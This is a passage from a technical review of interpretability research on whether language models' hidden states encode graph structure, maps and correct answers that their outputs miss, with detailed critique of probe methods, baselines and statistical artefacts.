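In these models, the first layer gives each edge a vector that reflects its place in the whole graph. In the second layer, some attention heads attend to the edges that touch the current node and others to the edges that touch the target. Cohen and colleagues propose that the model follows the edge at the current node whose vector is closest to that of an edge at the target. The distances between these vectors correlated at 0.92 with distances in a spectral embedding of the *line graph*. A line graph has a node for each edge of the original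 graph and links two nodes if their edges share an endpoint.

The six-node graph shows how the rule works. The simplest spectral embedding gives each edge a single number, taken from the second eigenvector of a matrix that describes the line graph:

| Edge | A–B | A–C | B–D | C–E | D–E | E–F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.48 |

Only the edge E–F touches the goal, F. At A, the rule moves to C because A–C is 0.80 away from E–F, while A–B is 1.08 away. At C, the edge C–E is much closer to E–F than A–C is, so the rule moves to E and then follows E–F to the goal. It finds the shortest path without a frontier, a list of parents or any backtracking.

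Spectral positions differ from the simple mixing of neighbours described earlier, which can't distinguish between nodes beyond a certain distance. A spectral position depends on every edge in the graph, so the hard part of finding a route is done once the vectors are computed. A probe could therefore correctly detect no search state in such a model, even though the model would still write the right path.

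Cohen and colleagues wrote this rule as a separate program, which scored 99.32 percent on the test set. The close match in accuracy is only limited evidence that the model uses the rule, because two methods that are almost always right must agree on almost every graph. Knowing whether they fail on the same graphs would be more informative. The program also appears to vary the number of eigenvectors by graph. One was enough for about 80 percent of graphs and the rest needed more, so a program that used a fixed number might do worse. However, the model's mistakes mostly occurred where other paths were only slightly longer than the shortest, which is where a rule based on approximate distances should fail.

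A further test supports the spectral account. Ten-node graphs have up to 45 edges, so Cohen and colleagues predicted that hidden states with fewer than 45 coordinates would be too small to hold the embedding. Models with 64 coordinates learned the task and a model with 32 did not, though it could learn when the graphs had at most 25 edges. But many other methods would also need more coordinates for more edges. It is also unclear how well the rule would work on large graphs, where many edges would have similar positions.

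### Maps from random walks and from shortest paths

Practice at finding routes doesn't necessarily give a model a better map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 4-by-4 grids. The nodes in each grid had new two-letter names, and the text gave the direction of each move, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

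The first version, which only learned to continue random walks, formed a clear map. By layer 8 of 12, a linear probe could predict a node's row and column from its hidden state with an R² of 0.93. The model also predicted valid next steps on 5-by-5 grids 98.3 percent of the time, although it had trained only on smaller grids.

The second version read a walk that visited all 16 nodes exactly once and then wrote the shortest path between two of them. It was perfect on new grids of this kind but scored 0 percent when the walk had any other length. On 5-by-5 grids, it found only 3.6 percent of the paths that ran straight from one edge to the opposite edge. Its hidden states barely distinguished nodes that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. Baumgartner and colleagues created the third version by training the second further on partial random walks. It handled walks of 10 to 50 steps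 with more than 97 percent accuracy but averaged only 42.2 percent on 5-by-5 grids.

Baumgartner and colleagues set the hidden states of the direction words to zero at successive layers to find out when each model stopped depending on them. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, zeroing them in early layers made the random-walk model fail almost completely, but zeroing them from layer 8 onwards had no effect. By then, the model had evidently moved the information into the hidden states of other tokens. The shortest-path models recovered only gradually as the zeroing moved to later layers, and they depended on the direction words throughout.

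The models that found routes had no clear map, which is almost the reverse of having a map but being unable to search it. But Baumgartner and colleagues did not ask the random-walk model for routes, so we don't know whether its map would have helped it find them. Their case that the other models lack a map relies heavily on PCA plots, which can miss structure outside the largest components. The training also differed in more than the type of path, because the shortest-path models were not trained to predict the walk itself.

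As with the word grids described earlier, a model that represents where the goal is doesn't need to search an open grid. The shortest-path models' failures on larger grids are therefore more likely to come from representing position poorly than from failing to track a search frontier.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a city of 100 by 100 kilometres with a road every kilometre and 1,024 named places. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on statements of the distance and direction between two places, then trained the same model on descriptions of the fastest routes. After each stage, they trained a small neural network to predict a place's coordinates from the model's hidden state for its name.

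| Training | Average error of the coordinate probe |
|---|---|
| None | 39.19 km |
| Distances and directions | 1.18 km |
| Distances and directions, then routes | 3.54 km |
| Routes only | 11.29 km |

Always guessing the centre of the city would give an error of about 38 km, so the untrained model's hidden states contained essentially no information about location. Route training made the probe less accurate in the model that had already learned distances and directions, but much more accurate in the model that had not. Shortest-path training can therefore create a rough map, but it can also blur one that is more precise than the routes require.

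Xia and colleagues also tested whether the model represents its changing position along a route. In the model that had gone through both stages, a probe could locate the current position at each step with an average error of 3.01 km. That model wrote the fastest route exactly right for 83.63 percent of the pairs of places it had not seen together, but it handled detours poorly. They altered one step in 10,000 routes that it had originally got right and let the model continue. It chose a valid next road in only 11.85 percent of cases after a change of road, 58.79 percent after a change of distance, and 43.61 percent after a reversal of direction.

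The model's hidden states contain both a map and a current position, yet the model can still get lost after one unexpected move. This may be partly because the position is imprecise. With roads 1 km apart, almost 30 junctions lie within 3 km of any point in the middle of the city, so a rough position isn't enough to determine which roads are available. The 3 km figure may overstate the model's uncertainty, since some of the error could come from the probe. The model also recovered better at places where routes in its training data often turned, which suggests it had learned familiar stretches of road better than the network as a whole.

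### A reasoning model in a maze

All of these models except Llama had been trained on the task itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, examines a general-purpose reasoning model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move through square grids that measured 7 to 15 cells per side and ranged from open rooms to mazes. It received the complete grid as text and reasoned before each move. Arghal and colleagues read its hidden states just before the reasoning began and just after it ended.

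A probe with one hidden layer identified the contents of cells (wall, open, agent or goal) with around 70 percent accuracy, while a linear probe never exceeded about 39 percent. The map was coarse, as the probe found most of the true goal cells but also labelled many nearby cells as goals. On the largest grids, only 7 percent of the cells it marked as the goal were correct, according to the researchers' conference poster. Its best guesses for the agent and the goal were still, on average, less than two cells from the true positions. The probe also received each cell's coordinates, so a probe given the coordinates alone would be a fairer baseline than random guessing.

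Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its own map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. If so, these failures contradict the idea that the map is sound and only the search is missing.

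That figure should be compared with what random moves would score. In an open room, two of the four moves are usually optimal, so a random move would be right about half the time on any decoded map. In the densest mazes, where there is usually one optimal move, the figure was only 37.4 percent. The true grid also accounted for the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9 percent of moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to choosing a single position each for the agent and the goal when the decoded map is blurred. Allowing several candidate positions raised agreement with the decoded map above agreement with the true grid, but it also makes more moves count as optimal.

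Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode plans. A probe had to predict the next ten moves at once, so it could not build a route from its own earlier guesses. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the first move from 41.5 to 66 percent. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe was more accurate on the hidden states from before the reasoning. The introduction's figure for five moves came from those states and is far above the 0.1 percent expected from random guesses. For seven moves, the probe scored 3.8 percent, against 0.006 percent for random guesses. The accuracy of the map probe fell from 75 percent before reasoning to 60 percent after it. They suggest that reasoning shifts the hidden states from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

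Beating random guessing is weak evidence of a plan, because routes often continue in the same direction for several cells. The result also doesn't show that the model had worked out a route in advance. The model reasoned afresh before each move, so when the researchers read the hidden states, it had not yet done the reasoning that led to the later moves. A probe that could extract the rough positions of the agent and the goal could predict some of those moves from the positions alone. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

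A reasoning model is most likely to hold a search state in its written reasoning. Before the reasoning starts, there may be no search to find, and after it ends, the model needs only the result. A probe applied while the model is comparing routes could test whether its hidden states track cells it has considered but not yet mentioned. If they track only what is already written, the model is keeping its search state in the text.

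## Do hidden states hold the right answer when the output is wrong?

If a probe recovers a graph's edges from a model that then fails to find a route, the model had the information it needed to find one. A stronger claim is that its hidden states already contained the answer. In the six-node graph from the introduction, a model might write B as the first move from A to F while a probe on its hidden states picks C, the correct move. If this happened regularly, the model would have worked out the correct move and failed only to write it.

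To test this, researchers have to score the probe and the output on the same questions. Average scores are not enough, because a probe with a higher average could still fail on most of the questions that the model gets wrong. Each question has one of four outcomes:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | Both right | Only the probe right |
| **Probe wrong** | Only the output right | Both wrong |

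When the probe is right about a question but the output is wrong, the model may have had the answer without giving it. Questions where only the output is right help check the probe. If there are many, either the model is guessing or the probe misses information that the model uses.

### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* reports all four outcomes for questions about planning problems, which are graphs whose nodes are states of the world and whose edges are actions. The study used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with 1,040 questions in eight tasks. Some tasks concern one or a few edges, such as identifying what changes when a truck is unloaded, while others concern the whole graph, such as identifying an action that can never become possible.

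The study calls the first ability "operational reasoning" and the second "structural enumeration". It tested open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 families. Operational reasoning improved when models were larger or wrote out their reasoning, but structural enumeration hardly changed.

The probe experiment described in the introduction used Qwen3.5 models of several sizes. On average, a linear probe classified candidate answers as right or wrong with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for the models' own verdicts.

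This experiment tests whether a model can judge an answer, which may be much easier than producing one. A model can check that A–C–E–F is a valid path just by looking up three edges, but to write the path it must first choose between B and C. When models in the same study had to identify an action that could never become possible, accuracy was 81 percent on yes/no questions with written reasoning, but 7 percent when they had to name the action themselves. A probe that detects valid candidates therefore does not show that the model could have generated one.

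The yes/no result also makes the verdicts' 50 percent average harder to interpret. The two tests may have used different questions or different mixes of valid and invalid candidates. But if models do much better on yes/no questions from the same benchmark, some of the gap between probe and verdict may come from how the study obtained or scored the verdicts.

### How much of the 32 percent would chance produce?

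As the introduction noted, the 32 percent of "externalization failures", where only the probe was right, is about what a statistically independent probe would produce. In general, if the probe is right with probability *p* and the output with probability *q*, independence gives

$$P(\text{only the probe right})=p(1-q)$$

The probe's exact accuracy is 65.7 percent, the sum of the two outcomes in which it was right. The table compares the reported results with those expected from an independent probe of that accuracy and from a coin flip.

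| Outcome | Study's label | Reported | Independent probe | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Successful | 33.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Only the probe right | Externalization failure | 32.0% | 33% | 25% |
| Only the output right | Spurious | 16.3% | 17% | 25% |
| Both wrong | Latent absent | 18.0% | 17% | 25% |

The probe was right on 64.0 percent of the samples that the model got wrong and on 67.4 percent of those it got right, so its accuracy was nearly independent of whether the model was right. Even a probe that guessed by coin flip would have been right where the model was wrong, which counts as an "externalization failure", in a quarter of all samples.

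The hidden states could have held the answer even if the model's verdicts were independent of the probe's. Random verdicts would be independent of any probe, including one that decoded a correct internal judgement. The probe's 64 percent accuracy on the model's errors could therefore reflect real information about the answer, but very different kinds of information could produce the same score.

Suppose the hidden states contained a clear answer on some of the model's errors and nothing on the rest, where the probe had to guess. Guesses on a yes/no question are right about half the time. The 18 percent of samples where both the probe and the model were wrong would then be the wrong guesses, and about another 18 percent would be right guesses. That would leave about 14 percent of samples in which the hidden states contained an answer that the model did not give, less than half of the reported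 32 percent.

Alternatively, the hidden states might contain only a weak clue on every question, such as the length of the candidate answer, if longer answers tend to be invalid. A probe could use that clue to reach 64 percent even if the model hadn't worked out any of the answers. The four percentages are consistent with both this case and the first.

The study describes its probe data as balanced between valid and invalid candidates, so always predicting "valid" would score 50 percent, below the probe's 66 percent. But the model's errors may still be unbalanced. If a model calls every candidate valid, all its errors are on invalid ones. A useless probe that always predicts "invalid" would then be right on every one of those errors, and "externalization failures" would make up 50 percent of all samples. To rule out such effects, researchers need the probe's accuracy on valid and invalid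 candidates separately, especially among the model's errors.

A much more accurate probe would reduce these doubts. In the introduction's example of a model that always answered "yes" and scored 50 percent, a probe was right on 89.8 percent of the questions. Even if that probe was right on every question the model got right, it was still right on at least about 80 percent of the model's errors. For the planning study, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 31 percent, which is worse than guessing.

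### Do the differences between tasks reveal different failures?

The study found fewer "externalization failures" on whole-graph tasks than on two of the tasks about actions and plans. It suggests that the answers to whole-graph questions may be harder to decode as well as harder to express. The last column below shows what an independent probe would produce if the model's verdicts were right half the time on each task, as they were overall.

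| What the question concerns | Probe accuracy | Only the probe right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of an action | 88% | 45.0% | 44% |
| Unnecessary steps in a plan | 77% | 40.5% | 38.5% |
| Facts that can or cannot become true | 71% | 25.2% | 35.5% |
| Facts that every successful plan must pass through | about 58% | 30.2% | 29% |
| Actions that can or cannot become possible | about 58% | 29.7% | 29% |

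On four of the five tasks, the probe's accuracy is enough to explain how often it is right when the model is wrong. A more accurate probe is right more often on the model's errors as well as on its successes, so the high rate for the effects of an action does not show that models are especially prone to suppress those answers. Accuracy does not explain the rate on the task about which facts can become true, where either the verdicts were better than chance or the probe tended to fail on the same questions as the model.

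A weaker probe also leaves more samples in which both the probe and the output are wrong, whatever the cause. The label "latent absent" overstates this evidence, since the hidden states may contain the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The study describes absence as a tendency on the harder tasks, where it still found many "externalization failures". It averages its results over several model sizes and three ways of prompting, so opposite patterns in different models could cancel out.

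### What would show that the model had the answer?

The study should compare the probe's accuracy on the model's errors with that of a predictor given only the wording of the question and the candidate answer. If that predictor did as well, the hidden states might contain nothing beyond clues in the text. Another problem is that the study compares the probe with the model's final verdict, which discards any information in the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no".

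The labels should also predict which changes correct an error. A different question format or a second attempt should help more often when the hidden states hold the right answer than when the answer is absent. Supplying the missing facts should help more often when it is absent. The best evidence would come from editing the hidden states along the direction that the probe uses. If the probe has found an answer that the hidden states hold, this edit should correct the errors where only the probe was right, while edits of equal size in other directions should not.

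An expanded version of the planning study includes a test of this kind. A program worked out which facts or actions were reachable in each problem, and the researchers added this list to Qwen3.5-27B's prompt. The complete list raised accuracy on the task about reachable facts from 55.4 to 70.0 percent. The researchers had predicted that it would mainly help with questions labelled "latent absent", because it supplied the missing information. But the list corrected 14.3 percent of those questions and 12.2 percent of the "externalization failures", which is not a detectable difference.

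The labels did not predict which errors the extra information would correct. However, the gap of two percentage points had a p-value of 1.0, which implies a small sample, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Besides supplying missing facts, the list could have helped the model express an answer it already had. The result still does not support using the labels to choose a remedy, and diagnosing a failed search would require more evidence than this comparison.

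### A counting error traced to a late layer

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, also looked for the component that produces the wrong answer, using a task that involves no graph. Five open-weight models had to count how often a word appears in a list, such as "apple" written ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered correctly.

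Linear probes nevertheless predicted the correct count from the last token's hidden state. In Llama-3.2-1B, their R² was above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was still 0.93 at the final layer.

To find where the wrong answer arose, Venkatesh used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers. It shows which number the model would favour if it stopped there. For ten apples in Llama-3.2-3B, the leading number was 10 on entry to layer 26 and 14 after that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the computation that follows attention. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, the model answered 10, and the same MLP favoured 10 over 14.

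Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count. There is reasonably good evidence that these late MLPs contribute to the wrong answers, but weaker evidence that the count they overwrite is correct. In Llama-3.2-3B, the leading number on entry to layer 26 was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, so it was correct for only one of them. In Llama-3.2-1B, the number entering the late MLP's layer was 12 for every published length, from 7 to 15 words. These models may have held a wrong or fixed number before the MLP changed it.

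Removing the MLP's contribution did not reliably restore the count either. In the smaller Llama model, setting the contribution to zero left the answer at 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and changed the answer to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. In the larger model, Venkatesh also replaced the contribution with its average over lists of distinct words. The model then answered correctly for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, was wrong by one for lists of 10 and 12, and still answered 14 for a list of 15.

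The probes may also have measured the prompt's length rather than the count. Venkatesh trained them on 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and each additional "apple" made the prompt one token longer. A hidden state that encoded only length would therefore let the probe predict the count just as well. Lists with nine apples and one banana, which the study used for another purpose, could distinguish the two explanations, because a probe that had learned the count of apples should predict 9 and one that had learned length should predict 10.

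Most of the layer analysis also relies on a single prompt for each condition. Venkatesh ran each condition ten times, but the models always chose their most probable token, so the repeated runs gave identical answers and added no evidence. A larger test with prompts of equal length could establish whether the models lose a correct count.

### When information about the next step fades

Some failures look more like a loss of information before the output stage. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to follow a line through an image and name the coloured dots along it in order. They added other lines nearby, without crossings, and probed the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B at the image patch containing the current dot.

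| Nearby lines | Probe for the current dot's colour | Probe for the next dot's colour | Lines traced correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 57.0% | 100% |
| One | 100% | 48.4% | 98% |
| Two | 100% | 36.6% | 28% |

The figures for the next dot come from the best layer of the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image before the language model receives it. The nearby lines did not affect the probe for the current dot, but they made the next dot harder to decode. Hong and colleagues conclude that the information needed to continue along the line starts to weaken in the vision encoder. If so, the model would be losing track of the line while it processes the image, and its hidden states would not hold the correct answer.

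In the row without nearby lines, the model traced every line correctly, but the probe identified the next dot only 57 percent of the time. The probe read a single patch, while the model could use the whole image, so the probe could miss information the model had. It would be a mistake to call the remaining 43 percent "spurious", as in the planning study, because perfect tracing can't be luck. The lower probe scores with two nearby lines also don't prove that the information was missing from the model.

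The six frontier models in the study also struggled to follow a line when other lines were nearby. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy on spirals fell from 94.7 to 20.3 percent as the turns got closer together. With reasoning, its accuracy on the tightest spirals was 55.5 percentage points higher.

### All the facts without the solution

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could combine facts that they read correctly. In one task, each card showed an edge of a graph and its weight, and the model had to find the path from A to H with the lowest total weight. Four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters read every edge correctly when they saw one card at a time. They found the correct path at least 94 percent of the time when one image showed four edges, but only 13 to 43 percent of the time when it showed sixteen,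 although the correct path still had three edges.

Every edge on the correct path had a weight between 1 and 4, and every other edge had a weight greater than the whole path's total. A model could therefore use a shortcut and find the path by linking the low-weight edges, so the failures need not reflect a limit on deep search. Finding facts among sixteen cards is also harder than reading the cards one at a time, and the main path experiment did not test that step separately.

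Dai and colleagues did test this in another task, where the model had to choose compatible items within limits on cost and weight. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all eight cards in the full image correctly in 362 of 400 problems, but solved only 5.8 percent of those 362. The researchers trained one set of probes on the hidden states just before the answer to predict whether each item belonged to the only valid selection, and another to predict whether the model's answer would be correct.

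With eight items in an image, the probes for individual items had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes for whether the model's answer was correct scored only 0.52 to 0.61. The models failed on at least 350 of the 400 problems at this size, so the item scores come mostly from failures. The hidden states therefore contained some information about the correct selection even when the model chose wrongly.

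Dai and colleagues do not treat these scores as "evidence that the model has already solved the task internally". Separate predictions about each item may not form a valid selection. If a probe classified each of eight items correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all eight right only 17 percent of the time. A probe might also reach a moderate score from individual cards, for instance if items with more compatible partners were more likely to belong to the solution.

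They then changed one item outside the solution to make it a tempting wrong choice, and kept the cases where this turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. In problems with four items, they replaced the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with those from the unchanged version of the same problem. Replacing the states after the language model's first layer corrected 96 percent of the errors. Replacing them at the 25th layer corrected 88 percent, but at the 28th only 3 percent. States from a different problem corrected none of the errors at the first layer.

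These results show that the model's choice could still change until late in its computation. But the replacements came from a prompt the model had answered correctly, so the results don't show that the failed prompt's own hidden states contained the right answer.

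## Could the gap be an artefact of the probe?

The case for a gap depends on a high probe or similarity score alongside poor performance on the same graphs. A probe can score well because it learned the graph from its own training data, or because the prompt's wording reveals the answer. A similarity measure can score well on vectors that record little more than which words appeared side by side. Even a sound score is weak evidence of a gap if it is compared with the wrong measure of the model's output.

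### The probe may learn the answers itself

A linear edge probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, but a 4-by-4 grid has only 120 pairs of words. The probe can therefore usually fit any set of edges, even a random one.

Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. In a *control task*, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and a probe of the same kind is trained to predict that label. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If those accuracies are 90 and 85 percent, selectivity is 5 points, and much of the probe's success on the real task may come from memorisation.

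One control for a graph probe is to train it on a random graph that has the same node names and stays fixed across all prompts. If the probe learns those edges as well as the real ones, it is probably memorising pairs of names. Dawes and colleagues prevented this by reassigning the names for every graph. Another control is to shuffle the training labels, which leaves the probe nothing to learn, so held-out accuracy well above chance would suggest a leak between the training and test data.

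The split between training and test data matters as much as the labels. Sion generated small graphs in families of 16 variants and put each family entirely in either the training or the test data. His probes for individual nodes were right 80 to 93 percent of the time on the training families, but only 24 to 31 percent on new ones, where guessing gives 17 percent. If he had split the variants at random, near-copies of the same graph would have been in both sets, and the probes might have scored very well on the test data.

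Choosing the best-scoring layer can also inflate a probe's reported accuracy. Suppose a researcher tests one useless probe on each of 32 layers, using 100 balanced yes/no questions. If the probes' errors were independent, the best one would typically score about 60 percent. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, avoided this problem by choosing the layer within each training set and using the test set only once, for the final score.

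### The prompt may give the answer away

A probe may only be detecting something obvious from the text. Di Cicco's study, which involves no graphs, shows how to check. He probed Qwen3-4B just before it began writing a program to predict whether the program would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. When he removed the linear effect of length from every coordinate, the probe still reached 0.842. The probe therefore detects more than length, although it could still be relying on other visible features, such as the type of problem.

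In graph tracing, an edge probe can establish little, because a short program that lists adjacent words in the walk recovers every edge the walk has used. No probe can beat this text-only baseline on those edges. The baseline is more useful for properties that require combining edges, such as the right first move, where a good text-only score means that the graphs contain a shortcut.

An untrained-model baseline applies the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights, to test whether the probe's success depends on training. A random network still carries each token's identity and mixes tokens together, so a flexible probe might recover part of the graph from it. In a related check, the coordinate probe of Xia and colleagues failed before the model had trained on their invented city, which suggests that its later success depended on that training.

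The words that a model is about to write can also raise a probe's score. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had models reason in text about puzzles with several candidate answers. In runs that ended with the right answer, they read the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6 percent of the time. The same kind of probe, trained on the final answer, scored 22.1 percent, close to the 18.6 percent expected from guessing.

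The final answer became easy to decode only when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy rose from 18.2 percent sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion to 85.7 percent one token before. This pattern is not general, since it reversed in Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, where a different probe decoded the final answer better than the next candidate. When a model reasons about a route, researchers should therefore test a probe for the first move at points where the model is about to name some other node.

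### When a text baseline beats the probe

Sion's *Before the Choice* (November 2026) shows why comparing a probe only with chance can mislead. He gave Gemma-4-31B graphs with two branches that ended in rewards and had it choose a branch. He wanted to know whether the hidden state just before the answer contained the second node of the branch the model did *not* choose.

His original target was the last node of that branch. Before probing, he found that this node had the smallest reward in the prompt in all 300 pilot graphs, so a program could find it without following any edges. With the new target, the probe had to pick the right node out of six in both graphs of a pair that differed on the unchosen branch. Independent random guesses would succeed on about 2.8% of pairs.

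| Predictor | Share of 293 pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Seven features of the text, plus the model's choice | 0.195 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.020 |
| Same probe, trained on permuted targets | 0.020 |
| Probe on the average of the prompt's word vectors | 0.000 |

The text features scored seven times better than chance without tracing any path. A probe score of 0.15 would have looked successful compared with chance, but it would still have been lower than the score from a few text features.

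The probe's failure does not show that the model ignored the unchosen branch, because Sion's later checks found that the probe could not reliably identify even nodes that the prompt named explicitly. It never learned to match the hidden state to the fixed vectors for arbitrary labels. When he instead represented each node by the hidden state at the point where the model read it, the score rose to about 0.69. But a rule that identified the chosen branch's node and then named the only other node at that depth scored 0.818, so the score of 0.69 was not evidence about the unchosen branch either.

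He then redesigned the graphs so that the unchosen branch forked, with one fork leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Paired graphs swapped the two forks, and he ordered the text so that the vectors for the candidate nodes were identical in both. A decoder given only those vectors and the model's choice could not score above 0.50. The new probe passed its sensitivity checks, for example by identifying a node on the chosen branch among twelve candidates with 0.886 accuracy. On the unchosen fork it scored 0.521, the figure given in the introduction. It reached 0.703 when a different text order allowed the vectors to differ.

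This null result is more informative than the original one because the probe worked on related targets. But it covers only one type of probe at one position, and its 95 percent interval, 0.480 to 0.557, does not rule out a weak signal. Sion estimated that a further test with 600 families would have only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he observed.

Han and colleagues tested their probe's sensitivity by adding an artificial final-answer signal to the hidden states. The probe still recovered the signal at a tenth of full strength. This makes it less likely that the probe was too insensitive to detect the answer, but a model might encode the answer differently from the added signal.

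### Local averaging can look like a map

The worked example on the six-node ring mixed the vectors by adding the average of each node's neighbours to its own vector. Mixing produces a map-like plot because it strengthens smooth patterns and cancels jagged ones, where a pattern is one number per node. Neighbours have similar numbers in a smooth pattern, so adding their average reinforces each node's number, whereas in a jagged pattern they have opposite numbers and adding their average cancels it.

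Any set of values on the ring is a combination of six basic patterns. One is constant, and PCA removes it by centring the vectors. The table shows what happens to the other five.

| Pattern | How many | Example | Multiplied by | Variance of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wave | 2 | 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½ | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Two waves | 2 | 1, −½, −½, 1, −½, −½ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alternating | 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 |

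In the one-wave example, node 1 has the value 1 and both its neighbours have ½, so mixing gives 1 + ½ = 1.5. The variances add up to 2 × 2.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 5, and the two one-wave patterns account for 4.5 of that, or 90 percent. Before mixing, all five patterns had equal variance, so any two accounted for 40 percent. Plotting the two one-wave patterns against each other produces the hexagon.

On a ring of *n* nodes, mixing multiplies a pattern with *k* waves by

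$$1+\cos\frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

so the smoothest patterns always come first. On a twelve-node ring, the two one-wave patterns account for only 50 percent of the variance, but they are still the two largest components, and the plot still shows a ring.

These smooth patterns are also the coordinates of the ring's spectral embedding. Park and colleagues took the close match between that embedding and Llama's principal components as support for their theory that the model minimises an energy. But neighbour averaging also predicts this match on a ring, and a similar one on a grid, so the match isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

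Distance correlation has the same weakness. The 66 pairs of nodes on the twelve-node ring show where its score of 0.77 comes from:

| Graph distance | Pairs | Distance between mixed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.58 |
| 3 to 6 | 42 | 1.73 |

The correlation between the graph distances and the vector distances is 22.27/√(169.09 × 5.00), or about 0.77. Here 22.27 is the sum of the products of the deviations from the two means, and 169.09 and 5.00 are the sums of the squared deviations for the graph distances and the vector distances. The correlation comes entirely from the 24 closest pairs being closer than the rest.

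A simple control is to compute the correlation only over pairs at least three steps apart. One round of mixing leaves no variation among those pairs, but a real map would still place nodes six steps apart further from each other than nodes three steps apart. Transformers have many layers, so they can mix repeatedly. After two rounds, the similarity between vectors varies with distance up to four steps, so a careful test would also try larger cut-offs.

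### Do language models average in this way?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* replies to Park and colleagues. An *induction circuit* combines two kinds of attention head, the units that carry out attention within a layer. A *previous-token head* copies information from each token to the next, and an *induction head* uses those copies to find what followed earlier mentions of the current word. If the walk contained "apple bird", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours in the graph, so the predicted word is always a valid neighbour.

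*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reports the effect of switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. With all heads on, accuracy on the grid was about 0.90 after a long walk. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered it to about 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30. Switching off random heads lowered it only to about 0.85. The grid was still visible in the PCA plot with the induction heads off, but disappeared with the previous-token heads off.

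Llama's hidden states can therefore keep their grid-like arrangement while accuracy falls by more than half, so the arrangement alone is not enough for accurate continuations. Individual hidden states also fit the averaging account. When "math" followed "plane", its hidden state tended to lie between the average positions of the two words. jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, also replicated the original geometry and tried to reconcile the two accounts.

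Neighbour averaging does not yet explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads work from the start of the walk. The delay can't be due to a larger number of mentions, because Park and colleagues averaged over the latest 50 tokens throughout. Real attention heads also transform what they copy instead of simply adding it. The reply suggests that *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) may give a fuller account, because its theory describes repeated averaging over a graph across both layers and context.

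Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that Llama does more than copy, because an induction circuit would have produced a single blend of the grid and the ring in their mixed prompts instead of the two orthogonal subspaces they found. The orthogonality is weaker evidence than it appears, because principal components are orthogonal by construction. Averaging over both sets of neighbours might also place patterns that are smooth on the grid and patterns that are smooth on the ring in different components. Running the averaging model on a mixture of walks would test this.

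Their other observational results are also ambiguous. Llama needed more context to learn the grid than the ring, which they attribute to a preference for simpler graphs. But a random walk revisits words more often on a ring than on a grid, so a model that only copied would also succeed sooner on the ring. On the ring, their version of normalised energy rose from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, although a better match to the graph should lower it. Both values are below the 1.07 expected from unrelated vectors. Their interventions on the hidden states are better evidence than the plots. They conclude that copying and a representation of the graph probably operate together.

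If averaging does produce most of the geometry, the open-weight models that Lepori and colleagues tested may have had traces of neighbouring words but no map. Their failure on the two-step rule would then be unsurprising. The gap between the scores and the behaviour would still be real, but it would no longer be evidence that the models had a map they could not use.

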